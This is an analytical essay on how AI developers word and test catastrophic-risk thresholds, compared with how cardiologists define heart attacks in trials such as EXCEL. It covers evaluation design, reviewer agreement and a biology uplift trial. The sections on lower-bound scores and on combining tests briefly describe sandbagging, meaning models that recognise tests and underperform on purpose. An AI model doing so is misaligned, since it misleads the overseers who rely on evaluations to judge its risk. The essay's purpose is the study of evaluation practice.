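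The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest, partly because it covers models that a company uses only internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require developers to set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. The centre could therefore choose a direct measure that is hard to judge or an indirect one, such as compute, that is easier to check. Most of the Act's measures would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, those orders are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That condition probably leaves too much to judgement for routine decisions, but emergency powers need some flexibility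 because nobody can list every emergency in advance.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill among lawmakers that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would not require proof that the stronger model was dangerous, but someone would have to decide how much stronger a model must be to trigger it.

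### Two documents and two definitions

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a compliance document separate from their voluntary framework. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, though OpenAI still calls its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's is the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, according to GovAI.

Separate documents let a company go further than the law requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can cover a dangerous model that is too small to fall under SB 53. But OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. If a model could help someone kill 200 people with a chemical weapon, the risk would be catastrophic under California law but well below the thousands of deaths that the *Preparedness Framework* covers.

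Even OpenAI's compliance document doesn't match SB 53 exactly. It gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example of severe harm, whereas the law also counts serious injuries. A chemical attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 300 would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's example. OpenAI doesn't present the example as exhaustive, so the mismatch may only be loose drafting, but employees who rely on the example could overlook a risk that the law covers.

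Anthropic's two documents can also cover different risks. The 2026 rewrite of its voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, all of which SB 53 covers in some form. A model could therefore be below every threshold in the voluntary policy and still pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. If Anthropic announced that such a model posed no catastrophic risk, the statement might be false under the law even if it was true under the policy. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company might find it difficult to show this if it had switched definitions without saying so.

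It is also unclear which promises California can enforce. OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, which suggests the company could break a promise in the *Preparedness Framework* without automatically breaking the law. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, so the attorney general could argue that both are binding. If a court agreed, voluntary promises would become easier to enforce, but companies would have a reason to make fewer of them.

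## Wording a condition so that judges agree

Doctors infer a heart attack from blood tests, symptoms and pictures of the heart, and two of them can read the same file differently. Cardiologists wrote the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (the medical name for a heart attack) to make them agree, and published its fifth edition in August 2026.

The fourth edition, from 2018, requires two kinds of evidence, according to *Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction*. The first is a rise or fall in the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. At least one reading must be above the upper reference limit, which 99% of healthy people stay below. The second is a sign that the heart muscle was short of blood, which can come from the patient's symptoms, a heart tracing, a scan or an X-ray of the arteries.

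Neither raised troponin nor symptoms alone are enough to diagnose a heart attack. Kidney disease and severe infections also raise troponin, and indigestion can feel like a heart attack. Requiring both an exact measurement and a sign from a short list excludes most of these false alarms.

The fourth edition also sorted heart attacks into five numbered types by cause, including type 4 (related to stents) and type 5 (related to bypass surgery). The fifth edition has three named types: primary (a sudden problem in a heart artery), secondary (another illness starves the heart of oxygen) and procedure-related (Nedungadi, *Top Things to Know*, 2026). It also sets separate troponin limits for men and women, which should make diagnosis more accurate, particularly in women, according to ACC's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026). The same patient could therefore have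 had a heart attack under one edition but not another, so a trial protocol has to name the edition it uses.

### Heart attacks during a procedure

Doctors disagree most about heart attacks that happen during treatment. Inserting a stent or sewing in a bypass damages some heart muscle even when everything goes well, so troponin rises in many patients who are fine. Cardiologists have to decide how large a rise counts as a heart attack.

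The 2007 definition of a heart attack set the blood-test threshold for stent procedures at three times the upper reference limit, a figure chosen "by arbitrary convention" according to *Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction following Elective Percutaneous Coronary Interventions*. Later editions raised it to five times the limit and also required new signs of poor blood supply. For bypass surgery the threshold was ten times the limit, again with a supporting sign. *Peri-operative myocardial injury and infarction* calls that figure arbitrary too, and reports that more than 90% of bypass patients reach it. The blood test therefore excludes few of these patients, and the diagnosis depends mainly on the supporting sign. Doctors diagnose a heart attack in 5% to 14% of patients if they look for that sign on a heart tracing, but in 20% to 30% if they look for newly dead muscle on a magnetic resonance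 scan.

The Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions (SCAI), whose members perform stent procedures, has a rival definition that requires a much larger rise in the marker. *Prognostically relevant periprocedural myocardial injury and infarction associated with percutaneous coronary interventions* compares heart attack rates among patients with stable heart disease who received stents. Under the third universal definition, the rate was 7% in a study that used a highly sensitive troponin test and 10% in one that used an older test. Under SCAI's definition, it was between 1.5% and 2.9%.

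### The EXCEL trial

EXCEL compared stents with bypass surgery for a narrowing of the left main coronary artery, which supplies much of the heart. *NOBLE and EXCEL* describes it as an unblinded noninferiority trial at 126 centres in 17 countries. The investigators wanted to show that stents were not meaningfully worse than surgery. Their composite endpoint was death, stroke or heart attack.

For heart attacks around the procedure, they used a definition close to SCAI's. A rise in a different blood marker, CK-MB, to more than ten times its limit counted on its own, and a smaller rise counted if there was supporting evidence. *Mechanisms and Definitions of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction* notes that the cut-off was the same for stents and surgery.

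Within three years, 15.4% of stent patients and 14.7% of surgery patients had an event. The investigators had decided in advance to call stents noninferior if the upper confidence limit for the difference was below 4.2 percentage points. It was 4.0, so stents narrowly passed. After five years, the rates were 22.0% and 19.2%, a difference that could have been due to chance. By then, 13.0% of stent patients and 9.9% of surgery patients had died.

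The choice of definition mattered because the two treatments cause heart attacks at different times. In the five-year results, 6.8% of stent patients and 3.5% of surgery patients had a heart attack unconnected with a procedure. Under the protocol definition, procedural attacks were more common after surgery than after stenting, which offset much of the later difference. In 2020 the investigators published figures for procedural attacks under both definitions.

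| Definition of a procedural heart attack | Stents | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| EXCEL protocol | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| Third universal definition | 4.0% | 2.2% |

Changing the definition moves the difference between the arms by about four percentage points, from favouring stents to favouring surgery. The difference in the composite would move by less, because some of these patients also died or had another event that counted. But the trial met its noninferiority margin by only 0.2 points at three years, so even a small part of that shift would probably have kept stents from being judged noninferior.

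The dispute became public in December 2019, when the BBC reported unpublished figures based on the universal definition. The European Association for Cardio-Thoracic Surgery then withdrew its support for European treatment advice on this disease. Critics objected that if a blood marker alone is enough, the ordinary effects of heart surgery can be counted as a heart attack. *Invasive Treatment of Left Main Coronary Artery Disease* also traces the controversy to the unusual definition, and contrasts EXCEL with NOBLE, a similar trial that excluded procedural heart attacks. In NOBLE, 28% of stent patients and 19% of surgery patients had an event, and stents failed the test of noninferiority. However, NOBLE also counted repeat procedures, so the definition of a heart attack explains only part of the difference between the trials.

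The EXCEL investigators replied that they had chosen their definition before the trial began and that a single cut-off treats both procedures alike. The universal definition requires a supporting sign, which doctors are more likely to find during a stent procedure because they are already taking X-rays of the arteries. The investigators also had troponin results for only about half the patients. Their best argument was that patients who had a procedural heart attack under the protocol definition were more likely to die of heart disease, by a similar factor after stents and after surgery. Under the universal definition, the link with death was very strong after surgery but unclear after stents.

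That is good evidence that the protocol definition counted events of similar importance in both arms. The investigators should still have reported the count under the other definition, because it gives the opposite answer. They had planned to collect data for both definitions, and publishing both counts with the main results would have prevented much of the dispute.

Under the 2026 edition of the universal definition, a procedure-related heart attack requires a complication in a heart artery within 30 days, according to HCPLive's *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction Replaces Numerical MI Type System* (2026). The definition has no marker cut-off, as the critics of EXCEL would prefer, and uses the same criteria for stents and surgery, as the investigators wanted.

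### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had similar trouble defining when AI has automated AI research. Its threshold covers any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security, but for now the company assesses only AI research itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), there are two ways to meet it:

- **Full substitution.** Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
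- **Dramatic acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration.

The cost limit is the easiest part to apply. If the research staff cost $500 million a year, models that could do all their work for $2.5 billion would qualify. The word "all" is also clear, but it makes the condition very hard to meet. A system that did 95% of the work would not meet it, although it might well meet the other condition.

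Anthropic took several attempts to word its test. From March 2025 its policy had separate thresholds for automating the work of entry-level researchers and for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published a new policy with a new test, which it has since revised twice.

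| Version | Test for acceleration | Question it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Does "progress" mean better models or more productive researchers? |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Capabilities improve at double the rate expected without significant help from AI | What if AI only makes up for a slowdown? |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Capabilities improve at double that rate and double the fastest sustained rate seen without such help | How should anyone measure capabilities as a whole? |

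Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) could be read in two ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the reading that refers to better models and added full substitution as a separate condition.

A worked example in the policy shows how much the interpretation of "double the rate of progress" matters. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for a 9-fold "effective scale-up". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, so the scale-up is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. A reader who doubled the 9 would get 18-fold, which is only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

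If AI doubles the rate at which researchers improve their methods while computing power grows as usual, methods improve 9-fold in a year and computing power grows 3-fold. The total is 27-fold, or one and a half years' normal progress. To reach 81-fold, methods would have to improve 27-fold, three times their usual rate. Even doubling that rate probably takes more than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort rarely produces twice the progress. A company could therefore cross the threshold much earlier under one reading of version 3.0 than under the other.

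The July revision dealt with a less obvious case. If the easy discoveries ran out, progress might halve without AI but hold steady with its help. Progress would then be double what it would have been without AI, which meets the threshold in version 3.1. Anthropic did not want to count this case, because steady progress is no sign of a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI. Version 3.4 therefore adds a comparison with the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models. It also changes "could lead to" further acceleration to "seems likely to lead to". Anthropic acknowledges in the list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

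### Judges who still disagreed

Version 3.4 is much clearer than version 3.0, but careful readers still applied it differently within four months. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's evidence that Anthropic had probably crossed it.

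Part of the disagreement was about the evidence, which was uncertain in ways that no wording could have fixed. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

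The policy could have defined its baseline more clearly. It compares current progress with a time when AI made no "significant" contribution to research, but doesn't say when that time ended. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, progress without it would have been slower than in METR's comparison period, so the true acceleration is larger than that comparison shows. Anthropic could fix this by naming the baseline dates. It could also name the index it uses to measure overall capabilities, since different indexes may give different rates of progress, just as different troponin tests can give different counts of heart attacks.

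The phrase "observe or expect" also allowed Anthropic to give different answers on consecutive days. The safety report for its newest model, dated 9 November, concluded with some doubt that the model did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced the next day that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that these can both be true, because the first judgement concerns one model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole. Version 3.0 concerned what "a model" could do, while the later versions mostly concern the pace of progress. A threshold should specify whether it applies to a model or to the company's research as a whole, and should use separate names for acceleration that has happened and acceleration that the company only expects.

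### "Significant", "many" and "hardened"

In May 2026, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" people such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. The current wording covers models that can replace scarce specialists, so reviewers no longer have to decide how much help is significant. The rewrite also lowered the required harm from catastrophes "far beyond" COVID-19 to ones comparable to it or worse. Anthropic said it rewrote the threshold to more closely match the danger it is concerned about.

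Most developers still rely on words of degree. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological thresholds compares the wording used by the Forum's members. Amazon used "material" uplift, OpenAI and Microsoft used "meaningful", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind used "significantly". The Forum concludes that developers must judge for themselves how much uplift is enough, which makes results hard to compare between companies. It suggests that the industry agree on what "significant" means.

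Reviewers can disagree about the same uplift study if a threshold doesn't define "significant". Suppose 10% of volunteers complete a task without the model and 20% complete it with the model. One reviewer may call the increase significant because the success rate doubled, while another may disagree because 80% of people still fail. A third may take "significant" in its statistical sense, which mostly reflects the size of the study. With 1,000 volunteers in each arm, a rise from 10% to 13% would just reach statistical significance. With 20 in each arm, a rise from 10% to 30% would not. A clearer threshold would specify the task, the people, the time allowed and the smallest increase that matters, such as 10 percentage points. Anthropic's 2025 wording did some of this by comparing the model with online resources from 2023 and assuming that attackers had funding and up to a year, but it left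 "significantly" undefined.

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which covers exploits in "many" hardened systems, has a similar problem. If a model breaks into six of the 20 systems that testers try, one reviewer may consider six to be many and another may not, because the other 14 held. The number of successful break-ins also depends on how many systems the testers try. A threshold defined as a share of a fixed list of systems would be better than a count.

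"Hardened" needs a reference point, as "raised troponin" does. OpenAI could define a hardened system as one with current updates and standard protections that a skilled human team failed to break into within two weeks. The definition would need a date, because a system that was hard to attack in 2026 may be easy to attack in 2028.

An exact number can be clear but badly chosen. The threshold of ten times the troponin limit for bypass patients is clear, but almost every patient exceeds it. A developer that replaced "many" with "at least five" would get more consistent judgements, but would need some reason to think that five systems are dangerous and four are not.

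### Testing the wording on real judges

Before adopting a definition, a developer can test whether reviewers apply it the same way. The developer gives two reviewers the same files, each describing a past or invented model and its test results, and asks them to decide separately whether each model has crossed the threshold.

The simplest result is the percentage of files on which the reviewers agree, but this can be misleading. If crossings are rare, two reviewers who almost always answer "not crossed" will agree on most files by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

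kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows hypothetical results for two draft wordings, each tested on 50 files.

| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers answer "crossed" | 8 | 1 |
| Only reviewer A answers "crossed" | 2 | 3 |
| Only reviewer B answers "crossed" | 4 | 3 |
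| Both answer "not crossed" | 36 | 43 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 65.6% | 85.3% |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.18 |

For draft 1, reviewer A answers "crossed" for 20% of the files and reviewer B for 24%. If they answered at random at those rates, they would agree on "crossed" for 0.20 × 0.24, or 4.8%, of the files and on "not crossed" for 0.80 × 0.76, or 60.8%, for a total of 65.6%. They actually agree on 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.65. By a common convention this is "substantial" agreement, while draft 2's 0.18 is "slight". With draft 2, at least one reviewer found a crossing in seven files, but both found one in only one of those files.

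Fifty files are too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for draft 1 runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, and the interval for draft 2 is wider. Four times as many files would halve the width of both intervals. Kappa also depends on how common crossings are in the set, so a developer should test both drafts on the same files and include plenty of borderline cases. If a threshold has several conditions, the developer should calculate kappa for each condition, because reviewers may agree that a model has crossed the threshold while disagreeing about which conditions it met.

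The disagreements are often more useful than the number. If reviewers split because the evidence in a file is thin, better tests may help. If they accept the same facts but read a word differently, the developer should change the word and test the new wording with new reviewers. A file describing a case where the pace of progress held steady, but would have halved without AI, would probably have exposed the problem with version 3.1 before Anthropic published it.

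Judges can agree on nearly every case and still be using a bad definition. Two doctors applying the 2007 rule for heart attacks after stent procedures would have agreed on nearly every patient, but they would have diagnosed heart attacks in many who had come to no harm. Trialists can check a definition by following patients to see whether those who meet it are more likely to die, as the EXCEL investigators did. AI developers can't do this without a record of disasters, but they can at least give reviewers some files whose answer seems obvious to specialists in weapons or cybersecurity, and rewrite the condition if the reviewers agree on the wrong answer.

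## Turning a threshold into tests and a decision rule

Reviewers need evidence to apply a definition, but nobody can check directly whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers therefore use indicator tests, whose scores they treat as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. They have to decide which task should stand in for the dangerous one, what score should worry them, and what to do when tests disagree.

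### OpenAI's two kinds of test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides tests into "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated, so OpenAI can run them on every model the framework covers. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. For biology, experts wrote questions about five stages of making a weapon, from first idea to release. Deep dives are slower and more expensive. They include attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations.

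The scores go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the panel may clear the model without further testing. If a score is above its indicative threshold, the panel doesn't have to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, because OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests are.

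Reaching an indicative threshold is therefore only a reason to look more closely, and most of these tests can't support much more than that. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help show that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. Anthropic found the same limit in its quick biology tests.

OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision (most of the models they flag have crossed the threshold) and high recall (they flag most of the models that have crossed it). It can't easily measure either, because AI developers have very few models that have definitely crossed a threshold. A hospital, by contrast, can check a new blood test against patients whose diagnosis is certain.

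### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. Its alert thresholds may combine test scores with expert opinion and other information. The distance between an alert threshold and the level is a safety buffer, which must be large enough to cover any progress before the next full assessment.

That progress can be fast. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's scores on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A company that considers 80% on such a test dangerous and runs a full assessment every three months would need an alert threshold of about 31% to allow for another 49-point rise. If it set the threshold at 70%, a model could score 40% in one assessment without triggering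 an alert and 89% in the next.

Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It checks later versions less thoroughly, but repeats the full assessment if a version has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. It may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. It may also move an alert threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level. This is reasonable when the threshold was too sensitive, but it means that reaching an alert threshold guarantees only an investigation.

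### Why a score is a lower bound

OpenAI treats each round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because someone may later find a better way to use the model. To get closer to the ceiling, it tests a version that almost never refuses, at the most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its testers should also give the model extra training, as an attacker could.

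The number of attempts also affects whether a test detects a capability. Suppose a model completes a hacking task once in every 20 attempts on average. Testers who run it ten times have a 60% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who runs it 200 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and 100 failures with a rate as high as 3%. These limits apply only to the prompts and tools that the testers used.

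Models may also do worse in tests than in real use, which is called sandbagging when they do it deliberately. OpenAI could respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or by using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. That estimate is difficult to make because testers have never seen the true score.

For AI research, Google DeepMind also looks at how much its models have sped up its own work. Other people might try much harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model in other areas, but it doesn't expect them to put much more effort into AI research than it does itself. Looking at its own work avoids some of the guesswork of elicitation, although it can only show an acceleration that has already begun.

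### A surrogate that misled doctors

Indicator tests resemble surrogate endpoints in clinical trials, which are measurements that stand in for an outcome that matters to patients, as blood pressure can for strokes. A surrogate can shorten a trial from years to weeks, but it is useful only if a treatment that improves it also improves the real outcome.

Doctors learned this from drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. Its investigators enrolled patients only after confirming that a drug suppressed their extra beats, so the surrogate had already improved. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to continue with encainide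 or flecainide or take a placebo.

After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The extra heartbeats were a warning sign, but suppressing them did not make patients safer, and the drugs could cause fatal rhythm disturbances.

A biology test can fail in the same way, because a link between scores and danger in one generation of models may not hold in the next. Among past models, those with higher scores may have been more useful to a potential attacker. But if a developer trains a new model on similar questions, its score may rise without the model becoming more useful to an attacker. A developer could also remove some facts from the training data, which would lower the score but do little for safety if users can look those facts up.

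A test can rule out a crossing as long as every dangerous model would score above the chosen mark. The worst surrogate for this purpose is one whose scores stay low as the danger grows. For example, a test about published methods could miss a model that is mediocre at recalling them but very good at inventing new ones.

### Combining several tests

Developers usually run several tests, so they need a rule for combining the results. For example, each of four independent tests of the same ability might correctly flag 60% of models that have crossed the threshold and wrongly flag 5% of models below it.

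If any positive test counts as an alarm, the developer misses a crossing only when all four tests miss it, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The rule therefore detects 97% of crossings. A harmless model has a 0.95⁴, or 81%, chance of passing all four tests, so 19% of harmless models trigger a false alarm. If all four tests must be positive, the developer detects only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of crossings but gets about one false alarm per 160,000 harmless models.

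The first column of figures below gives these results and those for two intermediate rules. The other columns give the results when the tests are correlated. In the middle column, all four tests give the same answer half the time and are independent the other half. Each cell gives the share of crossings detected, followed by the share of false alarms.

| Rule | Independent tests | Partly correlated | Always the same answer |
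|---|---|---|---|
| Any test positive | 97%, 19% | 79%, 12% | 60%, 5% |
| At least two positive | 82%, 1.4% | 71%, 3.2% | 60%, 5% |
| At least three positive | 48%, 0.05% | 54%, 2.5% | 60%, 5% |
| All four positive | 13%, almost 0% | 36%, 2.5% | 60%, 5% |

The rules give more similar results when the tests are correlated, and four tests that always agree are no better than one. Four sets of written questions are likely to share many errors. Tests that use the same weak prompts are also likely to share errors, because poor elicitation can make a capable model fail all of them. A model that recognises tests and underperforms on purpose could also fail them all. A developer with four similar tests would usually gain more from a different kind of test than from a fifth set of questions.

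The best rule also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose 10% of the models tested have crossed the threshold and the tests are independent. Under the "any positive" rule, only 37% of alarms would be correct, but only about 0.3% of the models without an alarm would have crossed. Under the "all positive" rule, about 9% of the models without an alarm would have crossed, barely below the 10% before testing.

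Flagging a model after any positive test is therefore a good first step if a more careful assessment follows. If that assessment confirms 90% of real crossings and 5% of false alarms, the two steps together detect 88% of crossings and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of harmless models. This assumes that the second assessment doesn't repeat the first tests' mistakes. OpenAI followed this order with Astra, running more evaluations after an early assessment that the model might be at the Critical level.

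### A randomised trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to check a surrogate is to measure the real outcome, or something much closer to it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with volunteers, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

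An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 volunteers to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI arm had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Each volunteer could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attempt a task as often as they liked. The volunteers knew which arm they were in, but the staff who assessed their work did not.

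The investigators registered the primary endpoint before the trial began. It required a volunteer to complete all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Each added task made success rarer, whereas adding events to a normal composite endpoint makes the outcome more common.

Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed all three. The table also shows the rates the investigators used to plan the trial.

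| Task | Expected, internet | Expected, AI | Actual, internet | Actual, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| **All three core tasks** | **18.8%** | **40.4%** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |
| Pipetting | – | – | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| RNA measurement | – | – | 6.6% | 10.4% |

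The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 volunteers. The difference on cell culture came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks separately, so this result deserves some caution.

The combined endpoint was hard to predict because it depended on both the success rate for each core task and the correlation between tasks. The investigators expected success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the three tasks in the internet arm. If success on each task were independent, 13% of volunteers would complete all three. The investigators assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would also tend to succeed at virus production, which raised the figure to 18.8%. Cloning and virus production turned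 out to be far harder than they expected. The actual rates in the internet arm would give only about 1% if the tasks were independent, but 6.6% of volunteers completed all three. Success was therefore strongly correlated, partly because volunteers had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

### What the null result can rule out

The trial had enough volunteers to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. The observed rates were much lower, and Hong and colleagues calculate that at those rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the number who succeed divided by the number who fail). The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

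The interval runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. The trial therefore gives good evidence against the 21.6-point increase that the investigators had planned for. It also gives evidence against a 10-point increase. But a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a rise of 6.6 points, is just inside the interval.

Whether the trial rules out dangerous uplift depends on how much uplift is dangerous. If a developer had set the threshold beforehand at an increase of 10 points, it could say that these models fell below it on this endpoint. If it had set the threshold at a doubling, it would have to call the result undetermined. If it had written only "significant uplift", it could defend either conclusion.

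Ruling out a doubling would take a much larger trial. If 6.6% of the control arm succeeds and the models have no effect, investigators would need roughly 460 people in each arm for an 80% chance that the upper confidence limit falls below 2. Detecting a real doubling with 80% power would take about 320 in each arm, by the formula used earlier for clinical trials. The 2026 trial had about 76 in each arm and still took eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory.

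Measuring partial progress provides more information from the same number of people. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps, the AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. They estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. After seeing the results, they also chose to pool all five tasks, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). These results make a modest benefit more likely than none, but much of the evidence comes from early or easy steps, and a model that helps with those may not help with the step that stops most people.

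The trial also suggests that written tests were a poor surrogate for practical help. Models of that period already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet novices who used them did not complete the whole sequence more often. Weak elicitation may explain part of the gap, since the volunteers had four hours of training in using AI and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at cell culture, and both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

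Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Skilled users or better tools might get more from the same models. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project. The result can't rule out danger from the much more capable models of late 2026.

### Fixed rules and judgement

Reviewers have to turn such mixed evidence into a decision, using a fixed rule or holistic judgement. A fixed rule specifies the tests, the scores and the consequences in advance. Under holistic judgement, reviewers weigh whatever evidence they have when the model is ready.

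Anthropic gave judgement a larger role in October 2024, when *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced what the company called a "more flexible and nuanced approach" to assessing risk. In the policy itself, Anthropic argued that rules for a rapidly changing field should be "iterative", and said it was applying the lessons of its first year. A test chosen before a model exists can easily be out of date by the time the model is finished. Under the new policy, Anthropic had to make a positive case, after comprehensive testing, that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, which rightly put the burden of proof on the company, at least on paper.

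In an online discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic objected that Anthropic no longer defined its evaluations in advance and that employees would "design and run them on the fly". Another participant replied that the old policy had never fully specified any evaluation or suggested that Anthropic would design its evaluations before training a model. If so, Anthropic gave up less than the critic thought, but the main worry remains that people who choose a test after working with a model can choose one that gives the answer they want.

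A similar argument followed Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, says some readers will probably be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. A voluntary rule is less binding than it looks, but a company that rewrites a published rule does so in public, whereas outsiders may never learn that reviewers interpreted a test result generously.

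The value of judgement depends on how well reviewers can tell real alarms from false ones. In a variant of the earlier example, a positive result on any of the four independent tests still raises an alarm, but reviewers can dismiss a result they find unconvincing.

| How reviewers treat positive results | Crossings detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all of them | 97% | 19% |
| Dismiss 10% of the real ones and 80% of the false ones | 96% | 4% |
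| Dismiss half of each | 76% | 10% |

Skilled reviewers dismiss most of the false alarms and almost none of the correct ones. Under the same written rule, reviewers who simply find reasons to doubt half the positive results miss almost a quarter of dangerous models. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two groups apart, because both can give plausible reasons for each dismissal. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

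Trialists can use some judgement without favouring one side if they make their decisions before they know who received which treatment. After registering their plan, Hong and colleagues replaced their main statistical test with one that suits small numbers. They also lowered the standard for success in virus production, because the original standard was unrealistic with the supplies they had provided. They made both changes before they knew which volunteers had used AI, so they couldn't choose the version that gave a particular result.

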